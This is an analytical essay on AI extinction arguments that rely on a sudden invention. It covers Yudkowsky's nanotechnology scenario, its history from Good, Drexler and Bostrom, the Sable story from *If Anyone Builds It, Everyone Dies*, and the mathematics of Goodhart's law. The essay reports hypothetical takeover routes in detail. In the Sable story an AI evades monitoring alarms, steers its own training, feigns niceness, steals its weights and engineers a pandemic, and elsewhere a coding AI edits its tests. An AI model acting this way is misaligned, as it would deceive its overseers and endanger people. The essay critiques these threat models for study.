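# AI extinction arguments that depend on a sudden new technology

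## What happens in the story, and what must be true for it to work?

People who expect artificial intelligence to cause human extinction do not agree on how it would happen. In the best-known account, the cause is a sudden new technology. An AI becomes a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It is also misaligned, which means its goals differ from what its makers or people in general want. It invents something that nobody else has and nobody can counter, and uses it before anyone can respond. Supporters think this is roughly what to expect from a mind so much more capable than ours. Critics call the invention "magic", their word for a capability described only by its result, with no explanation of how it would be achieved, how long that would take or what it would cost.

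### The scenario in "AGI Ruin"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the usual modern reference, *AGI Ruin* (2022). It is a long numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) to kill everyone. The second item makes the general claim that a sufficiently powerful mind, given any reasonably good channel for influencing the world, would have little trouble building up overwhelming power that does not rely on human infrastructure.

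In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with an internet connection gets a laboratory to make some molecules. The molecules build tiny machines, which build more capable ones, and these copy themselves and spread around the planet unnoticed. Then everybody "falls over dead within the same second". There is no war, and nobody learns that there was an enemy. The machines are a form of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology that would build things, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Whether anyone could build such machines is a disputed engineering question. Yudkowsky had told versions of the story for years before 2022 and has revised it since.

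Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound" model. He picked nanotechnology because he thinks existing technical analysis already shows the least that it could do. He expects a superintelligence to find a method at least as good, but does not predict that it would choose this one. A good defence against nanotechnology weapons would therefore do little damage to the general claim, since the AI could pick another method. Evidence that the machines could not exist, or would take decades to develop, would do more, because it would undermine the lower bound itself. The general claim might survive even that, but without its worked example. *AGI Ruin* also mentions other points at which an AI becomes dangerous, such as when it breaks into enough computers to build a smarter successor, or when it can handle people as if they were machinery. Yudkowsky does not follow either through to an ending in the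 same detail.

### Six premises

The scenario takes a paragraph to tell, and it contains a number of claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The AI's abilities grow fast.
2. The AI's goals differ from ours.
3. Those goals give it a reason to remove human control.
4. It invents a decisive technology with little physical access to the world.
5. The technology frees it from human industry.
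6. It acts before anyone can respond.

Premise 1 concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the AI researcher Katja Grace's chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A looser usage fits the present debate better, with days to months counted as fast and years or more as slow.

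Yudkowsky's evidence for fast growth starts with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. It is weaker evidence about laboratory work, because AlphaZero could play enormous numbers of games without consequences for losing. Yudkowsky remarks later in the list that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive to train on.

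Yudkowsky supports premise 2 with the example of human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception. Training an AI hard on some target may likewise fail to give it that target as its goal. One case is not much to generalise from, but Yudkowsky thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again. He also argues that because human ratings contain systematic errors, an AI that learns to maximise its ratings learns the errors too.

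Premise 3 needs its own argument, because an AI with peculiar goals could in principle leave people alone. The usual argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that an AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Yudkowsky assumes at the start that his readers accept this, and later summarizes it as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The premise is about control, and in the scenario killing people is the surest way to take control from them.

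Readers sometimes confuse I. J. Good, whose idea supports premise 1, with Charles Goodhart, whose law AI researchers cite in support of premise 2. In 1965 Good, a British mathematician, described the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. AI researchers use Goodhart's law to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard. Neither idea implies the other, because an AI could improve itself very quickly and still have goals that people are happy with, and a badly chosen measure can do harm in a system that never gets smarter.

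Most of the charges of magic are aimed at premise 4, the invention step. Yudkowsky also uses the word, but he means real technology that works for reasons the onlooker does not know. He writes that an air conditioner would be magic in the thirteenth century because people who saw the design would still not understand why the air comes out cold. He is mainly thinking of ways a superintelligence might manipulate human minds, but the point also applies to machines. Both uses of the word can be fair. A superintelligence seems likely to do things nobody foresaw, but that gives us no reason to believe in any particular one of them, or to expect it by a particular date.

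Premise 5 is easy to overlook. An AI runs on chips and electricity that people produce, so it would soon stop running if it killed everyone before it could produce its own. The invention therefore has to replace the industrial economy as well as serve as a weapon. Nuclear weapons could serve as the weapon, but they would wreck the industry the AI needs. *Contra EY*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky, focuses on the time before the invention exists. Until the tiny machines work, the AI sits on "motionless computers" and needs people to carry out every experiment. That hardly matters if the period lasts an afternoon, but if it lasts ten years, any of the people the AI relies on and means to remove might notice its plan.

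The standard term for premise 6 is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) reports Bostrom's reasoning that a faster takeoff widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals. In Bostrom's historical examples, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. A six-month lead matters much more if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts a decade.

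On the same page, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees. He writes that new technologies usually spread and that big groups usually overtake small ones. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. The scenario in *AGI Ruin* avoids this objection because the owner of a weapon can win without out-producing anybody, but the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4. Premise 6 could also be false even if premise 1 is entirely true. Grace cautions that AI could come to outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many different parties controlled the copies.

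The story needs all six premises to be true, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the story has about a 26% chance. At 95% each, it has about a 74% chance. This calculation is useful mainly as a check on overconfidence. As defenders of the argument rightly point out, it covers only this story and leaves out every other way a misaligned AI might defeat humanity. When Yudkowsky talks of a lower bound, he means that he thinks there are many such ways.

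*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also treats fast catastrophe as a chain of conditions and traces disagreements to the link that each side finds implausible. It describes three typical routes. In the first, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and is guarded only by a narrow set of permissions, so the AI doesn't need to invent anything. The second is purely digital and can also be fast. The third is innovation in the physical world, where testing is slow, and the paper concludes that the fast version of this route fails however intelligent the AI is. Yudkowsky's scenario is of this third kind. If that conclusion is right, his example is a poor one for his purposes, though the other two routes remain possible.

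### Three speeds

The story relies on the word "fast", which covers three speeds: how fast the AI gets smarter, how fast it turns intelligence into a working invention, and how fast the invention spreads through the world. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Takeoff speed is the most studied of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But it criticizes forecasters for going from very capable AIs to nanotechnology within a year or two, when almost nobody works out how hard nanotechnology is to develop. Some technologies are harder to develop than others, whoever is developing them. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AIs, and estimating how long the work would take. It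 could name only one public example of this, a study of solar power.

On the speed of invention, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares concede the basic point. The website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page called *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which grants that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The trip now takes an hour and twelve minutes, two and a half times faster than before, and no car could make it more than three times faster. In general, if a fraction *p* of a job is thinking and the thinking speeds up *s* times, the whole job speeds up by

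1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If waiting for physical tests takes up a tenth of the time needed to develop an invention, unlimited thinking speed makes development only ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fraction is not fixed. A better thinker can find the answer in old data, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after its scientists improved their methods. This seems right, but the project still took thirteen years, and they don't estimate how much the waiting would shrink in the case that matters.

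In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish between an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade, and their conservative scenario for AI gives a ten-million-fold increase. They accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow progress. One of their answers is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computing and simulation even if medicine made no progress. This is a good answer for their purposes, but it does not help Yudkowsky's scenario, which depends on one particular technology arriving in much less than ten years.

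Experts disagree widely about this speed. Their estimates of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000, according to Robert Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, recorded in October 2025. Cotra said that how worried people are about AI tends to depend on how much they think it will boost research and invention.

Ordinary inventions spread as fast as people adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both from the later stages in which users adopt the products and adapt to them. A machine that copies itself could spread without customers. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories about a micron wide whose numbers can double in less than a day. At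 one doubling a day, a single object of that size, weighing perhaps a trillionth of a gram, would need about 80 days of unchecked growth to reach a million tonnes. That is very fast by industrial standards, but nowhere near a second. Everyone dies together in the scenario because the machines wait and then strike at a set time, so the spread can be fairly slow if nobody detects it. The algae example doesn't show how long it would take to design such a machine, which on the same page Yudkowsky and Soares call a separate question.

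### Warning signs and precautions

Someone who doubts premise 1 and someone who doubts premise 4 may both call the story far-fetched, but they should watch for different evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of public speakers on AI risk, separates the objection that extinction scenarios are "magical thinking" about how AI develops from the objection that physical and infrastructural limits prevent a fast takeover. New evidence of AI speeding up AI research would weaken the first objection but have little effect on the second.

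If the danger comes from premise 1, the place to look is inside AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that if progress were rapid in the laboratory but adoption outside were slow, outsiders would see little of that progress until the companies decided to deploy. This is a reason for the transparency requirements and early warning systems that Cotra wants. Premises 2 and 3 call for tests of what an AI is aiming at and whether it accepts being shut down. For premise 4, the things to watch are laboratories that make molecules to order and automated experiments; for premise 5, robots and factories that run without people; and for premise 6, how quickly governments could detect an attack and respond.

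Yudkowsky doubts that warnings would help much. He expects many problems to appear only once an AI is already dangerous, several at about the same time, and he thinks a first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. This fear is reasonable when applied to an AI's goals, which it could hide, but less convincing when applied to laboratory work, which takes materials, equipment and staff and becomes harder to hide the longer it goes on.

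## Where did the story come from, and how has it changed?

The story combines two older ideas. One is a machine that improves itself, which goes back to Good's work in 1965. The other is a machine that copies itself until it overruns the Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, cites writers who voiced this fear in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s. By 2008 Yudkowsky had put the two ideas together, so that the first machine invents the second. Most of the changes since then concern how much the argument depends on the second machine.

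### Before the two ideas met

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. This argument takes up one paragraph. Much of the paper is about how brains hold memories and meanings, because Good thought building the machine would require a better understanding of human thought.

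The machine Good described invents only better machines, and he gave no timetable for it. He was also hopeful, writing that human survival depended on building the machine early. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky later opened a paper on the intelligence explosion with this passage but left out the condition, though most of his own work is about it.

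Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). It would use self-copying machines that he called assemblers. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an account of his later dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley, lists the benefits he foresaw, including perfectly precise manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system.

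Drexler also warned that artificial plants with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants, and that artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days", as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him. That estimate covers only how long the bacteria would take to spread, not how long they would take to invent. He was worried about accidents, which could happen without a superintelligence. He listed "thinking machines" alongside assemblers as a separate threat to life on Earth. He set out the detailed engineering case in a later book, *Nanosystems* (1992), and Yudkowsky still relies on it.

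In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He expected progress to become much faster after that, but he didn't tie this to a specific technology. He compared the change to one in evolution, where animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can solve them faster by using a model of the world in their heads. Yudkowsky's later view that a superintelligence could do most of its engineering by thinking is similar. Vinge's argument is a reasonable one for faster invention in general, but it doesn't show that any particular invention will follow.

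*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists nanotechnology and superintelligence as separate dangers. Bostrom ranked the sudden ways humanity might end, roughly from most to least likely. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody switches off, and, in fourth place, a badly programmed superintelligence. An accident with nanotechnology came sixth.

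The nanotechnology entry contains most of the detail. In it, a malicious person releases bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Bostrom argued that such a weapon would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. It would also be hard to regulate, since making it would take neither rare isotopes nor large factories. The superintelligence entry is one short paragraph in which somebody asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and the AI turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom wrote that this could happen "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Much of the later literature is an attempt to justify that assumption.

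Bostrom ranked accidents low because careful engineers could prevent them, for example by making replicators that need a chemical not found in nature. Such precautions depend on the designer wanting to be safe, so they would not help if the designer were a misaligned AI.

### The mail-order version

Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) gave the story its familiar form. An AI works out how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order. Someone it has paid, blackmailed or fooled receives the vials and mixes the contents. This produces a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, which the AI uses to build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might go from solving protein folding to having nanotechnology in about a week.

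This improved on Bostrom's assumption because it explained how a program with no hands could start to act on the physical world, using laboratories and couriers that already existed. Its weak point is the one-week timeline, since ordering and delivery would use up most of the week and leave almost no time to correct a design that fails.

### Was nanotechnology a good example?

The nanotechnology example bothered some people who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. *For FAI* (2013), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, began with a post by someone who worked on materials and was "fully convinced" that an AI smarter than people could take over the Earth. (FAI stands for friendly AI, an older name for AI whose goals are good for people.) The poster thought that nanotechnology was not the best way for the movement to present its case.

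Part of the complaint was about physics. Moving single atoms means overcoming strong bonds, and the equations involved become much harder to solve with every extra particle. The poster compared the task to building with Lego by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same image on the If Anyone Builds It website, but they use it to describe ordinary chemistry, and compare molecular nanotechnology to placing each brick by hand. They think ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, offer a way to get from ordinary chemistry to molecular nanotechnology. The poster doubted that a lack of intelligence was the only obstacle.

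The poster's other objections would apply even if the physics worked. An AI is less likely to win by using nanotechnology specifically than to win somehow, so a detail meant to make the story more convincing makes it less probable. The nanotechnology also set off "every crackpot alarm" the poster had, and physicists were among the people the movement hoped to attract. The poster also thought it was unnecessary, since a superhuman AI could manipulate people, rig elections and kill its enemies.

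Some of those who replied agreed. Another reader had always taken nanotechnology to stand for any powerful new technology, or a new use of an old one, and argued that with a dozen candidates, the chance that at least one would work is pretty high. If twelve technologies each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 72%. But the chances are probably not independent. If the main obstacle is that experiments take years, it could hold up all twelve, and the chance that at least one works would then be little higher than the chance for the most promising one.

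The poster seems to have been right about how scientists would react to the example. But nanotechnology was also meant to free an AI from needing human industry, and rigging elections would not do that.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that biological robots could do the industrial work instead. Animals show that a largely self-contained industrial base can double in one to three days and turn air, power and simple feed into large numbers of working bodies. The essay also explains why the choice of technology matters for human survival. If a weakly superhuman AI had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three attempts at correcting its goals, but they could expect fewer if it could build self-replicating computers in a closet.

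### Bostrom's more general version

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument less dependent on one machine. Its chapter on takeover, which Katja Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology, and making money. An AI strong in some of these could use them to acquire the others.

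An ability counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. By definition, then, an AI with a superpower in technology research will invent things that nobody else can. It is uncertain whether an AI could reach that standard by thinking, before it had laboratories of its own.

Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself; the AI takes over that work and sets off an intelligence explosion; it plans in secret while pretending to be nice; and it then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone to remove opposition. He included Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario as an illustration. In Bostrom's own sketch of the attack, self-replicating weapons spread around the world in amounts too small to notice and go off everywhere at a set time. The simultaneous deaths in *AGI Ruin* follow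 the same plan.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference that a much more intelligent AI would be much more powerful. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans a huge advantage over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had come before humans, with no such effect, so a superintelligence might have no more advantage over us than an elephant has over a mouse. In the discussion below Grace's summary, a commenter asked whether humans owe their power to general intelligence at all, or to being better at storing and passing on information. That objection is weaker, because AI may well be very good at this too. Davis's is harder to answer, because he disputes the only historical case that supports the inference.

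### The Sable scenario

*AGI Ruin* returned to a specific nanomachine in 2022. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which spends three chapters on a longer and slower story. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the plot chapter by chapter.

In chapter 7 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Overnight its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognise thoughts about escape. It has no direct internet access, so it influences its own training. It repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, because Galvanic will later reinforce whatever thinking led to the solutions. AI in Context's *Differences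 between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but does not, because a proof would attract too much attention.

In chapter 8, companies install Sable on their networks. The copies begin to cooperate, steal the file that contains the model, and run it in secret on 2,000 chips. Over about five months, Sable gathers money, human helpers and access to biological laboratories. It also sabotages rival AI projects, though it cannot reach some military laboratories. Sable still depends on human industry, so it looks for a way to weaken people without destroying that industry.

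Sable chooses a disease. A specialised version of it designs a virus that causes something like a cold and, about a month later, twelve types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of them and are in short supply. Patients need individual cures, which Sable's public version can design, so governments and companies use every available chip to run it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. The cancers come back the following year, and robots replace the missing workers.

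In chapter 9, three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence, and in about a week it develops artificial ribosomes that can build with materials stronger than protein. It then makes machines as strong as diamond that copy themselves from elements in the air, perhaps as often as once an hour. The remaining humans die. Sable may kill them on purpose, or they may die because it boils the oceans to cool its reactors or covers the farmland with solar collectors.

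On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one of many paths to the same end, not as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have improved itself at once, which would have moved the story from the opening of chapter 7 straight to chapter 9. They chose the slower version partly because readers find very fast stories harder to believe.

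AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story that moved it even closer to existing technology. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one huge mind. AI in Context wanted to show that the danger might not require major breakthroughs in how AI is built.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found the people in the story less believable than the AI. Galvanic does no real safety testing on a system that can settle a famous problem in mathematics. A terrible plague goes on for years, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI. Slowing the story down makes the technology easier to accept, but it also gives people more time to notice what is happening, so the plot works only if they keep failing to notice.

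### Does Sable use nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that Part II deliberately focuses on a takeover in which the AI has nothing like a general ability to build with atomic precision. Yet "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" appear in the book, and Clara Collier pokes fun at them as a Yudkowsky classic in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*.

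Both statements are accurate, because the website's sentence is about the takeover in Part II and the machines appear after it, in chapter 9. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves class the machines as molecular nanotechnology in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* Harms (2025), a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, that no nanotechnology appears until the AI fully controls the planet. SuperSummary and Kraus give the same order of events: the pandemic, then superintelligence, then the self-replicating factories.

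People lose control in chapter 8 but don't die out until chapter 9, after the tiny machines arrive and partly because of what those machines build. People might have died out anyway, since the population was already shrinking and Sable already had robot factories, but this is unclear from the story.

Harms's correction still leaves the difficulty that the takeover depends on an invention, which is now the virus. The virus has to spread around the world before anyone understands it, cause a dozen delayed cancers, and leave enough people alive to keep the power on. An AI that is not yet a superintelligence has to design it.

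In her reply to Harms, Collier notes that biomanufacturing plays a very large role both in the Sable story and in earlier ones from the same institute. She argues that it might fail because the data do not exist or because simulations are not accurate enough. The biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do such things without many rounds of slow experiments. Kraus has a similar doubt about self-replicating factories, especially if the AI is only moderately superhuman. In the book a full superintelligence builds the factories, so this doubt is a stronger objection to the virus than to the factories.

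The virus has one advantage over the nanomachine because viruses already exist. Bostrom had already described in 2002 how Australian researchers, who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. This is good evidence that a small change can make a virus much deadlier, but weaker evidence for Sable's virus, which has to do several complicated things on schedule.

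### What stayed the same

Every version since 2008 has included a sudden invention that people cannot counter in time. In the 2008 version, nanotechnology comes a week after protein folding is solved. The interval is still a week in the 2025 version, but it runs from superintelligence to the first artificial ribosomes.

The AI starts that week in a very different position in the two versions. In the 2008 version, it has an internet connection and somebody to mix the vials. In the 2025 version, it has had three years to prepare and has robots, factories and no serious opponents. Those conditions make a one-week timeline easier to believe. They also make the speed matter much less, because nobody could interrupt the work even if it took ten years.

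Yudkowsky's own expectations seem to have changed less than the story he tells the public. The If Anyone Builds It website still has a long page in favour of nanotechnology, describing replicators that drift through the air until almost everyone has inhaled one, then release botulinum toxin on a timer. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to find something at least as powerful, and think a lead of a few months could be enough for it to destroy every competitor. But they say this guess is not critical to their argument, and they left the analysis out of the book.

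The three main versions are therefore open to different objections. Proof that molecular nanotechnology is impossible would weaken the 2008 and 2022 versions but not Sable's takeover. All three would have a serious problem if someone proved that nobody, however intelligent, can engineer new biology without years of trial and error.

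## What does Goodhart's law contribute?

Premise 2 is only that the AI's goals differ from ours. Many people and companies also have different goals, and we survive them. AI researchers use Goodhart's law to explain why a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would be much worse. The popular wording of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits to a 1997 article by Strathern.

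In AI, the measure in Goodhart's law is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the AI pursues in place of what people value. A proxy might be a game score, the number of tests a program passes, or the ratings people give to answers. Developers use proxies because nobody can write down everything people care about.

The argument for doom runs as follows. While the AI is weak, raising the proxy mostly does people good. As it becomes more capable, it pushes the world towards an extreme where the proxy and human good come apart, and people do not survive there. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call the underlying claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but they set out the usual case for it in four steps:

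1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define exactly.
2. An AI with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object long before that point, which gives the AI a reason to remove them early.
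4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It can work through people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. They assume an AI that can optimise without limit. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster, and for which goals. Predicting extinction requires the quantitative version, but they suspect that any model detailed enough to test even the weak version would be extremely hard to analyse.

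### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. In the example from *Embedded Agency*, a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

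In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a proxy and the goal changes outside the usual range. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are usually correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of long answers. These tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but an AI that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without improving them.

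In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose, as when a coding AI edits the tests its program has to pass. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold once models could.

The basketball team still does better than it would by drafting at random, so regressional Goodhart gives little support to the extinction argument. The argument depends mostly on extremal Goodhart, to explain why the outcome is bad, and adversarial Goodhart, to explain how the AI gets past the people checking on it.

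### When does harder selection stop helping?

A simple model shows how much depends on the type of error. Suppose an AI ranks its options by a score

*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is an option's true value to people and *X* is an error that is independent of *V*.

Let *V* and *X* both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an option scores *u*, the two parts add up to *u*, and since they have the same distribution, each supplies half of it on average. Therefore

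E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2.

Half of any apparent gain is real. If the AI picks the top scorer from 1,000 random options, the expected true value is about 2.3. With a million options, it is about 3.4. The expected true value keeps rising without limit as the number of options grows.

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, the reason is usually that one of them is huge. Suppose an option is either good (*V* = 1) or bad (*V* = −1) with equal chances, and the error is larger than *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. If the AI accepts only options that score at least *t*, their average true value is

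E[*V* | *U* ≥ *t*] = 2*t*/(*t*² + 1).

With a threshold of 2, the average is 0.8, and nine in ten of the accepted options are good. The average falls to about 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and about 0.02 at 100. By then the AI would do about as well choosing at random, because the options with the highest scores are the ones with the largest errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If *V* has a finite average, *X* is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than the tail of *X*, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove a converse, that the expected true value rises without limit if the tail of *X* is light enough and *V* has no upper bound.

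*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar distinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, they find a strong form, in which the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

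"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because the AI ends up doing no better than if it had not optimised at all. With an independent error and a simple threshold, it cannot do worse. A more valuable option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as options in general. This failure would make the AI unhelpful, but it would not kill anyone. For optimisation to cause extinction, the proxy and human good have to be connected, so that the AI raises the proxy by lowering human good.

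Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the heavy-tailed case describes real systems. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and then train the AI to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can earn an enormous score while hardly straying, by very occasionally producing an answer that is vastly overrated. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two fairly small reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about the reward models of 2024, but they warn that errors in later ones could be heavy-tailed, and that the errors are probably not independent of true value anyway.

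### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supplies the missing connection. In its model, people care about *L* features of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. The AI's proxy covers only some of the features, and the AI keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

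"Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows in its first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. This doesn't require the AI to be hostile to those features, because it can always score a little higher on the proxy by giving up a little more of them.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this must end badly. However low a level of welfare someone names, the AI will eventually push people below it if two things are true:

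- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, for every level of utility.)
- At least one feature that the proxy leaves out can fall low enough.

The first condition seems reasonable for most things people value. The conclusion depends more on the second, as one of the paper's examples shows. A website ranks posts, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 2 each, the other two start at about 6.8 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Total value starts at about 17.6. It can rise to 20 as the AI shifts resources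 towards revenue and engagement, but it falls to about 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

That website is worse than the one they started with, but it is far from a catastrophe, because the neglected features fell only to zero. The theorem implies unlimited harm only where things can get worse without limit. Human survival seems to fit, since air, water and temperature can all reach levels that would kill everyone. But the AI must also be able to push them that far, which the theorem assumes.

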